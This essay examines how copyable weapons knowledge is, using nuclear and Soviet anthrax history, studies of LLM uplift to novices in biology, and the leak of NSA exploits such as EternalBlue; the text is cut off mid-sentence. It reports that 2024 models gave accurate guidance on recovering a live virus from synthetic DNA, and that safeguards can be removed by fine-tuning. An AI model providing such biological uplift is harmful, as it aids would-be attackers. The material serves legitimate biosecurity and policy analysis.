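# Copying weapons-relevant knowledge: what the spread of cyberweapons suggests about controlling access to AI models

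## What does it mean that a weapon, or the knowledge behind it, can be copied?

Governments trying to stop the spread of weapons have mostly focused on objects, such as missiles, warheads, enriched uranium and the machines that enrich it. Making another one takes materials and labour. But weapons can also depend on information, such as technical reports, programs that break into computers, and artificial intelligence (AI) models, which developers store as large files of numbers. Anyone who has one of these can copy it and still have the original. Hacking tools have spread beyond their makers' control several times, and those cases are the best available evidence of how much harm easy copying causes. Governments and AI companies now face a similar question when they decide who may use the most capable models.

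### The terms

*Dual-use knowledge* serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, the genome of the 1918 influenza virus helps vaccine researchers but could also help someone trying to recreate the virus. *Explicit knowledge* is the part of such knowledge that people can write down and pass on as a text, drawing or file. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives the example of Iraqi scientists who worked from the specifications in a 1960 report on centrifuges. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice or from one another and that a written account does not fully convey. Carrigan's example is Iran's centrifuge programme, which lost a significant number of machines before its engineers worked out that sweat from the assemblers' bare hands was unbalancing them.

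A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, like the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which let strangers read passwords out of a web server's memory. A *patch* is an update that removes a vulnerability. The maintainers of the software affected by Heartbleed released one on the day they announced the flaw. An *exploit* is code that makes use of a vulnerability, such as EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to use a flaw in Windows. The US standards institute, NIST, defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. In ordinary use, *zero-day* also means the flaw itself, which has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of it, or an exploit for that flaw. A *cyberweapon* is software built to spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems, usually by combining exploits with a means of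 delivery and a payload. The standard example is Stuxnet, which used several zero-days and damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. A *worm* is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, as the Morris worm did across the early internet in 1988.

*Model weights* are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, as companies do when they install one of Meta's Llama models on their own servers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Hosted access* means using a model over the internet while the provider keeps the weights and can monitor or withdraw the service. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI's computers run the model and send users its answers.

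### The economics of copying

Long before computers, Thomas Jefferson described the properties that set information apart. In an August 1813 letter to Isaac McPherson about patents, he compared an idea to a candle flame, from which a neighbour can light his own candle without leaving the first man in the dark. Once someone has divulged the idea, he added, "the receiver cannot dispossess himself of it."

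Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves as much of it for everyone else. Goldfarb and Tucker (2017) argue in *Digital Economics* that this matters more than the low price of a copy, since a firm whose next unit costs nothing behaves much like any other firm. The larger change is that anybody can reproduce bits, at almost no cost and with no loss of quality, whether or not they made the original. A country that buys a missile does not gain the ability to make more, so the seller keeps control of supply. But someone who obtains an exploit can supply it to others as well as its author could, so every recipient is a possible new source and can send it abroad about as cheaply as next door.

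Goldfarb and Tucker say all this holds only when there is no deliberate legal or technical effort to exclude people. Such efforts have had some success with music. Most of the studies they review found that free online copying reduced the industry's revenue, but streaming services later drew some listeners away from unlicensed copies. A record company does well if most people pay, but an authority that wants to keep a dangerous file from a handful of determined people gains much less from stopping most copying, because one leak may be enough for them to get it.

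The review also describes how digital technology makes it cheaper to track what people do. Hosted access depends on this. A provider that keeps the weights on its own machines can see each request and refuse some, which the publisher of a downloadable file cannot do.

### Four things someone might copy

A centrifuge, a scientific paper on a pathogen, an exploit and a file of model weights are all expensive to produce the first time, but they differ in almost everything that comes afterwards.

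| | Cost of the first copy | Cost of the next copy | What else a user needs | Does it stop working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Years of engineering | Materials, precision parts and skilled assembly, every time | Uranium, many more centrifuges, trained staff | Yes: it wears out or breaks |
| Paper on a pathogen | A research project | Almost nothing | A laboratory, biological materials, tacit knowledge | No, though a vaccine or treatment can make the finding less dangerous |
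| Exploit | Expert time to find a flaw and write reliable code | Almost nothing | A way to reach computers that still have the flaw | Yes, on each computer whose owner installs the patch |
| Model weights | A training run on a large number of specialised chips | Storage and bandwidth for a very large file | Hardware to run the model, and whatever the task itself requires | No, though newer models may overtake it |

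The table includes the centrifuge for contrast, but its drawings would belong in the row below, next to the paper. Most weapons similarly combine a part that can be copied freely with a part that can't, and the risk from a leak depends on which part had been stopping people from making the weapon.

Unlike the other files, an exploit can stop working because of what other people do, even if they never touch the copy. It also fits the economists' definition less well. Copying an exploit takes nothing from its first owner, but using it can, since each attack gives defenders another chance to notice the flaw and repair it. An intelligence agency that holds a zero-day therefore has its own reason to keep the number of users small. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such reason, because one person's use of the weights doesn't make them less useful to the next.

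### How the worry took shape

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the best-known modern statement of this worry, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Nuclear weapons had required the resources of a state, but Joy feared that weapons based on genetics, nanotechnology or robotics would require little more than knowledge and cheap equipment. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", as quoted in PrincetonInfo's *Manifest Technology*.

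Joy worried about two dangers that are easy to confuse. The first was that knowledge would pass to "extreme individuals". The second, which The Register (2000) took to be his main concern, was destructive self-replication, in which an organism or machine copies itself without needing human help. A stolen document poses only the first danger, but a worm poses both because people can pass it around and it also spreads unaided.

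Brown and Duguid (2001) replied in *Don't Count Society Out* that Joy had extrapolated from the technology alone. They recalled energy experts who in 1974 expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, then met resistance from regulators, boycotts and farmers who pulled them up. These examples show society slowing a technology that needs customers and building permits. They are weaker evidence about a file that one person can post anonymously, though the reply still has some force there, because what happens after the posting also depends on institutions.

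The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper separates data hazards, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The paper also describes attention hazards, such as pointing to the most dangerous item in a public library, which saves an adversary the search. In this scheme, an exploit or a set of model weights is a data hazard, and locking up the file does not stop the idea from spreading or keep people from drawing attention to it.

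Bostrom also notes that spies, leaks or imitation can pass military research to the other side, so that "we battle our own inventions." But he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starts with a thought experiment in which physicists in the 1930s discover how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The discoverer could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would prompt clever people to guess the reason, and scientists in other countries would find the answer independently. Bostrom generalises from this to the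 hypothesis that, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, policing and global governance are limited, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

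### The argument

Put in order, the worry comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability is information: whoever has the text, code or file can do the harmful thing.
2. Information copies cheaply, and nobody can recall a copy.
3. Copies reach people who will misuse them.
4. Therefore control must act before the first uncontrolled copy exists.

The third premise depends partly on how many people hold a copy. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. If the figure were exactly one in a million and copies went to people at random, the chance of at least one such person being among the holders would be about 0.1 percent for a thousand holders and about 63 percent for a million. Real copies do not go to people at random, and those who look hardest for a weapon are more dangerous than average. The premise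 also depends on motive. Far more people will steal money than will destroy a city, so a tool useful for ordinary crime needs to reach only a modest number of people before somebody misuses it.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion also assumes that nothing useful can happen after the copy is out, and that nobody else will produce the same thing independently. Joy and Bostrom both went beyond this conclusion. Joy wanted scientists to refuse to work on the dangerous technologies, which would put control before the invention itself. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", mainly because others can rediscover the knowledge, and looks to surveillance that could catch people preparing an attack, whatever they know. He sees some use in narrower steps. In one, which resembles hosted access, a few closely monitored companies would sell DNA synthesis as a service, and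 customers would not own the machines.

The first premise is weakest for physical weapons. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can't be copied from a document. When Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, nine states had nuclear weapons and no one believed that a non-state group had ever possessed one. Pathogens are easier to copy, since they reproduce and synthesis machines can turn a published sequence into genetic material, but the user still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

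For hacking tools, the premises hold up rather well, but the inference from them to the conclusion is weak. The code gives an attacker most of what an attack requires, copying it is trivial, and criminals and states have both used leaked exploits such as EternalBlue. But a patch can still protect computers after an exploit has leaked. The harm then depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable computers install the patch, so control that comes after a leak can still prevent a good deal of harm.

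Which premises hold for an AI model depends partly on how its developer provides it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models that spread cheaply once their weights are available. For open-weight models, the second premise holds in full. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, by training the model further. With hosted access, users get no copy unless someone steals the weights, but they can still try to misuse the service, so the developer has to guard against misuse as well as theft. The first premise is uncertain in both cases because it depends on uplift, meaning how much better someone performs a harmful task with the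 model than with the other resources available to them. A model can explain a laboratory technique, for example, but the user still needs a laboratory. Rediscovery also has a commercial counterpart, since several companies train models of similar ability. Withholding one model therefore protects people only until a would-be attacker can get a substitute, meaning another model or tool that gives comparable help with the same task.

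## Why is information about a weapon often not enough to build one?

A drawing of a nuclear bomb doesn't provide the nuclear material, but materials are only part of the difficulty. Several governments with drawings, money and trained scientists still spent years making a weapon that somebody else had already made. Sociologists who studied these programmes attributed much of the delay to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Researchers on biological weapons now disagree about how much of this skill a weapon requires and whether an AI model can supply it. If a model can, written knowledge becomes more dangerous in the hands of an untrained reader.

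### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the bomb could be uninvented, contrary to what most writers on nuclear disarmament assume. The physics will survive in textbooks, but designing and making a bomb also takes skills that exist only in people, and these are lost if those people die without training successors. In their view, after a long enough break in design and production, perhaps two generations, a government could not simply copy a bomb from the surviving drawings. It would have to reinvent much of the work, with no guarantee that this would be easier the second time. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared the skill to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but very few can explain.

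The 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*, takes its first evidence from Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory. The idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber gave newcomers five lectures. Another physicist, Eugene Wigner, had advised a friend not to join because the rest would be easy once the plutonium was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the whole laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on problems in metalwork, explosives and electrical timing that the physicists had expected to be simple.

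Some of what the Los Alamos scientists lacked was ordinary information that could be written down once someone had measured it. In 1944, for example, they found that plutonium from reactors emitted far more stray neutrons than their first small samples had, which ruled out the simplest design for a plutonium bomb. The history of Los Alamos therefore shows that knowing nuclear physics was not enough to build a bomb, but it leaves open how much of the rest was tacit knowledge.

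MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and some of the fastest computers in the world. Even so, they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Where the programs fell short, they relied on what they called judgement. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer knows, and had given up. Production depended on judgement too. Factories at that time sent Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, 150 to 200 queries a month about each weapon system, asking whether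 a nick or scratch on some part mattered.

The designers had a motive to call their experience irreplaceable, because many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban said much the same, and that the laboratories' computing specialists did not claim their programs were sufficient, though they might have liked to. A harder problem is that the designers had spent their careers on compact, efficient weapons, in which a small error could spoil the result. They conceded that errors matter less in a larger, cruder bomb.

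### What happened to the copies

Later nuclear weapons programmes provide the third body of evidence. If drawings were enough to build a bomb, a country that received them should have finished much faster than the Americans did, at least once it had the nuclear material.

| Programme | Help from an earlier programme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | None | First test after about three years |
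| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | A detailed diagram and description of the bomb used on Nagasaki, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | First test after four years, with a near copy |
| Britain, 1947–52 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory | First test after five years, with an altered design |
| Livermore, from 1952 | Access to Los Alamos's documents | First two tests failed in 1953; first success in March 1955 |
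| China, about 1955–64 | Training and equipment from the Soviet Union, but no full design | First test after about nine years |
| Pakistan, from about 1974 | Reportedly, the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested | Several years to master the design |

The Soviet case comes closest to a test of copying from documents alone, since nobody from Los Alamos joined the project. Its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments despite what Fuchs had given them. The British knew some of the people as well as the plans, but they also struggled. In 1944 they planned a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people,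 more than 1,000 of them on the weapon. They also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. That could easily account for most of the time, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say nobody can therefore tell how long the design alone took. They also note that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that building a bomb requires direct contact with experienced designers. Livermore failed twice despite having American nuclear material and documents, but its staff had deliberately tried an unusual material instead of repeating what Los Alamos had done. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less in the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs,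 which three of the four countries that followed the United States made faster than the Americans had.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's government had collected the open literature on nuclear weapons, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised furnaces, presses and instruments from Western companies. International inspectors found at least five bomb designs, each better than the one before, but none was finished. Part of the delay came from an Israeli air raid in 1981, which destroyed the reactor that might have supplied plutonium, but the programme also lacked people who knew how to use what it had bought.

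Equipment can eventually replace some of the skill. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In the method's early days, a laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. The article concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined state from getting nuclear weapons, but makes the programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. A delay can still be useful because it gives other governments time to notice and respond.

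### A bomb designed from library books

In the 1960s, Livermore tested what a few capable physicists who were new to nuclear weapons could do with only unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment's name came from a worry at the time about which country would get the bomb next and how many more would follow. Many people have taken the experiment as proof that nuclear secrecy no longer protects anything.

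The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that collects declassified government records, has published the surviving documents. Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, meaning that building a few such weapons would affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could put questions to the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that experts might give something away without meaning to, even by raising an eyebrow.

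Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory gave it a hypothetical test in April 1967. They had chosen a plutonium bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, although they thought the uranium type used on Hiroshima would have been much quicker to design. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results than about how interesting the problem was.

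Whether the bomb would have worked is still partly secret. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, noted that censors had removed the laboratory's verdict from the public version of the report. What remained was unfavourable. Livermore's own calculations, made with programs the young physicists did not have, gave different results from theirs, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The only evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague, James Frank, had told him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein suspected a yield of a few kilotons at most.

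Documents released since then give some evidence that the experiment succeeded. The National Security Archive reports that Frank told officials at the time it had been a success, and that a State Department notice described the result as a workable design. The government still withholds the details, so outsiders cannot tell what Frank meant by success or how he judged it. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the three in the experiment were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

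The credible paper design shows that by the mid-1960s very good physicists could get through the design stage without any contact with people who had done it before. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which secrecy could not have hidden. But the design is little evidence that they could have built one. The Livermore report assumed explosives plants, workshops and a reactor, and put the plutonium facilities at about $60 million, with running costs of around $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. The physicists also could not be certain that their design would work, because newcomers have only calculations, whereas American and Soviet designers had calibrated theirs against a long series of real explosions.

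MacKenzie and Spinardi did not dispute any of this. They mention earlier reports of students drafting roughly feasible bomb designs, and treat the basic principles as permanently public. Frank himself told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

### The anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk

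A pathogen-based weapon should be easier to copy than a bomb, since a small sample is enough to start from. The Soviet Union tried to copy such a weapon from one of its own facilities to another. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes the case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*.

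Scientists at an institute in Russia had designed an anthrax weapon, and the authorities wanted to produce it at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. They sent the plant extensive written protocols and samples of the agent, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them and fill the gaps in their knowledge. Even with this help, adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, the local conditions and the staff's skills took three years of experiments and tests. Production took five years in all, and the resulting weapon differed from the original, as the British bomb had. Ouagrham-Gormley reports that another plant had similar trouble with the Soviet smallpox weapon.

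Stepnogorsk belonged to the same state as the institute that wrote the protocols, so a lack of money, equipment or official permission cannot explain its problems. Its workers were not amateurs either. But the plant had to produce a military weapon in a factory, and a small group that wanted to hurt people on a smaller scale could avoid some of those problems, so the case is better evidence about state programmes than about terrorists.

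Ouagrham-Gormley uses the case to argue that tacit knowledge comes in several forms:

- *Personal knowledge* is what one individual has learned over years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, so that a scientist may do something essential to an experiment without being aware of it. Another person picks it up by working side by side with the first for a long time.
- *Communal knowledge* belongs to a team. No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up, even if everyone keeps their own skills.
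- *Organisational knowledge* lies in an institution's working practices and ways of reasoning, including how it divides up tasks and whether people can learn from each other's mistakes.

The nuclear interviews contain good examples of the communal kind. Other designers reviewed every American bomb design at length before it went into production, so each design reflected the judgement of more people than its named designer. The distinction also explains why recruiting a single expert may disappoint a government or a terrorist group. Most covert programmes also start with little of the right expertise, and to avoid detection they tend to organise their work in ways that keep people from learning from one another.

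### Can an AI model put the skill into words?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, argues that arguments of this kind have made people complacent. It says that safety assessments of AI models wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. Its main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb in 2011, without formal expertise. The paper also reviews attempts to write down the steps by which scientists construct viruses, and concludes from them that people can convey much of the work in text.

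Brent and McKelvey list "elements of success", the things a person must get right in a technical project, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA that anyone could buy. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They also object that the usual tests overlook how much a model might help somebody who already has training.

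The Norwegian case shows that one untrained person can sometimes do difficult technical work from written sources. But that person succeeded, and the many people who tried something similar and failed are less well documented. Making an explosive is also different work from keeping cells or viruses alive. In the conversations, experts found a model's instructions to be correct, but no novice had to follow them.

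Ouagrham-Gormley answers this argument directly, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She writes that a user without basic knowledge of a field cannot tell whether a model's instructions are correct, and experiments have found critical errors in such instructions that a non-expert would miss. Even with perfect instructions, the user would still lack laboratory skills and the experience to adjust for local conditions. She accepts that scientists working side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but she objects to treating that part as the whole.

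Much of the disagreement is about what happens when an experiment goes wrong. An experienced biologist can look at the result, suspect a cause and ask a sensible question about it. Brent and McKelvey's position implies that a model can guide a beginner through the same process. In Ouagrham-Gormley's view, the beginner may not notice the problem, may describe it badly, or may accept a wrong answer. Researchers can test this by putting beginners in a laboratory.

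### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology, the largest of its kind up to that time. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind ChatGPT and similar systems.) Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

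The participants tried five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve, but they had to find their own methods and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

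| Outcome | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The difference in growing cells was just short of statistically significant for the full group, but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

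Because so few people completed the later tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from slight harm to more than a doubling. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the share of people who got through was larger in the AI group than in the control group. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish.

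So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI. Its planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The 5.2 and 6.6 percent completion rates therefore don't prove that AI gives no help.

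Both the AI group and the internet group named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching somebody do the work conveyed things that text did not. For DNA assembly, the models often proposed incorrect sequences and supplies. The AI group submitted its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but got the right materials at about the same rate, which is close to what Ouagrham-Gormley predicted. People who used the models more were also no better at growing cells.

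However, more than half the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had considered difficult for beginners because biologists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Some supposedly tacit skills can evidently be learned from videos, web pages and repeated attempts, and researchers who assume otherwise without testing it may overestimate the protection that such skills provide.

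### The computer-based study

In the same month, researchers at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, each did coding tasks either only with AI or only without it.

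AI multiplied the beginners' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The headline result describes this as being 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, somewhat more than threefold. That is a large gain, although the beginners with AI still got most answers wrong.

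Beginners with access to AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison gives little indication of how they would have done with more time. On many tests, an AI model working alone did better than a beginner with access to one. Most beginners (83 percent) made some attempt to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. But they often failed to recognise or use the best answer available to them.

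In the one exception among the eight sets of problems, a long virology task, the researchers gave participants the scientific paper that described the method they needed. The group without AI scored 58 percent and the group with AI 53 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where a model would have helped most. The result fits the idea that the models helped mainly by making explicit knowledge easier to find and use, but it is only weak evidence because the test had flaws, including a missing part of the instructions.

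### Why both results can be right

The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in AI ability is unlikely to explain the gap. But the studies measured different things. A correct answer completed the task in the computer-based study, while participants in the laboratory study still had most of their work to do after finding one. They also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts to find it by other means.

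To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80 percent of beginners can find a workable method on the internet within several weeks, and that 8 percent of those who have a method can carry it out. About 6.4 percent will succeed. A model that gave every beginner a perfect method would raise this to 8 percent. A trial with 76 people in each group would almost certainly miss that difference, even though the same model could greatly improve their scores on an exam about methods.

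The gap is also partly statistical. The laboratory trial did not rule out a substantial benefit, and an increase in the odds of a correct answer is not the same quantity as an increase in the chance of completing a task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit skill, but this goes beyond their evidence, because none of their participants handled any equipment. They acknowledge that they do not know how their findings carry over to a laboratory. The laboratory trial was limited too, because its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, as a real weapon-maker would.

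Both studies concern beginners, and the two sides disagree less about trained users. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts find and fix problems in their experiments, though they would still have to test the results by hand. Hong and colleagues likewise say that trained researchers can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. A group with a few competent biologists may therefore gain more from a model than an untrained individual does, but neither study measured this.

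The figures also date quickly. Developers have since replaced the models of mid-2025 with much stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. They expected users to become more skilled and specialised biology models to make fewer mistakes in genetic sequences, and they thought software might connect models to automated laboratory equipment. Automation could matter most, because a machine that carries out a procedure reduces the skill its user needs, as machines did for copying DNA.

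### Instructions that a computer can follow

An exploit is already explicit knowledge, written in a form that a computer can run. Its author needed skill to find the flaw and make the code work reliably, but much of that skill is now built into the code. Somebody can run EternalBlue without understanding the Windows flaw it uses, much as a technician can use a modern DNA-copying machine without knowing how its inventor got the reaction to work.

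Code is also easier to reproduce exactly than a physical weapon. Weapons engineers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their documents had never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory could make the same bomb twice. Batches of material varied, suppliers went out of business, and workers filled gaps in the specifications from experience. A copied file is identical to the original, and thousands of computers may run the same version of a vulnerable program. An attacker can therefore use the code in another country without the years of adjustment needed at Stepnogorsk, as long as the target computers still have the flaw. Using hacking tools still takes some skill, particularly against a well-defended network. But a person who downloads a working exploit gets much of the expertise that went into it without meeting whoever wrote it, whereas the Soviet Union had to send its scientists to Kazakhstan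 along with the protocols.

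## What happened when the NSA's hacking tools leaked in 2016 and 2017?

On 14 April 2017, an anonymous group published EternalBlue online, an exploit that the NSA had written by 2012 at the latest and had used for spying for at least five years. Within eleven weeks of the leak, North Korea and Russia had each used it in a worm that spread to many countries. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) treats the episode as a rare chance to see what happens when an exploit of this quality suddenly becomes freely available. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, reconstructed much of the timeline from press reports and security companies' findings.

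### The Shadow Brokers

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers first appeared on 13 August 2016. It published a batch of hacking tools and promised to auction others, as Pagliery reported in *Hacker Claims to be Selling Stolen NSA Spy Tools* (2016). The group said it had taken the tools from the Equation Group, the name the security company Kaspersky gave to a team of hackers widely believed to belong to the NSA.

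The tools soon proved real. The network equipment maker Cisco found that they exploited several flaws it had patched years earlier and one it had not known about. Unpublished documents from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, then tied the tools to the agency, according to security expert Bruce Schneier's updates to *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (2016).

The auction failed. The Shadow Brokers wanted about $560 million, but by the end of October they had received 69 bids worth about $1,400 in total (Fortune 2016). Losing bidders would not get their money back, nobody could inspect the goods, and a buyer would have attracted police attention. In January 2017 the group offered individual tools for hundreds of thousands of dollars, found little interest, and gave some of them away. It had not yet revealed that it had EternalBlue, so the low bids are weak evidence of what that exploit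 was worth. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a comparable exploit would now sell for around $10 million.

How the tools left the NSA remains unknown. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, says that somebody may have broken into a server from which the NSA launched attacks, or that an employee may have left the tools on a remote computer by mistake. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (2017), Schneier recalled his 2016 guess that Russia was responsible. He had reasoned that whoever stole the files had kept quiet since 2013 and was now sending the US government a warning. Others suspected an NSA contractor arrested in 2016. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, wrote after the later attacks that it was still unclear whether an insider or a foreign government had taken EternalBlue.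 The answer would matter to anyone guarding a similar file, because vetting staff does not protect a tool that they must copy onto outside servers to use.

### A patch, and then the leak

Early in 2017, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaws that the Shadow Brokers' tools could exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March (*MS17-010*, 2017). Two days later, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a short US government notice, encouraged users to install the patch. It warned that an attacker could take control of a computer remotely, but did not mention the NSA or a theft.

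When the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue a month later, it was therefore no longer a zero-day. Anyone who had installed the update was safe from it, but many people and organisations had not.

EternalBlue was unusually well suited to a worm. Halstead and Righetti call it an "elite exploit", by which they mean one with four features:

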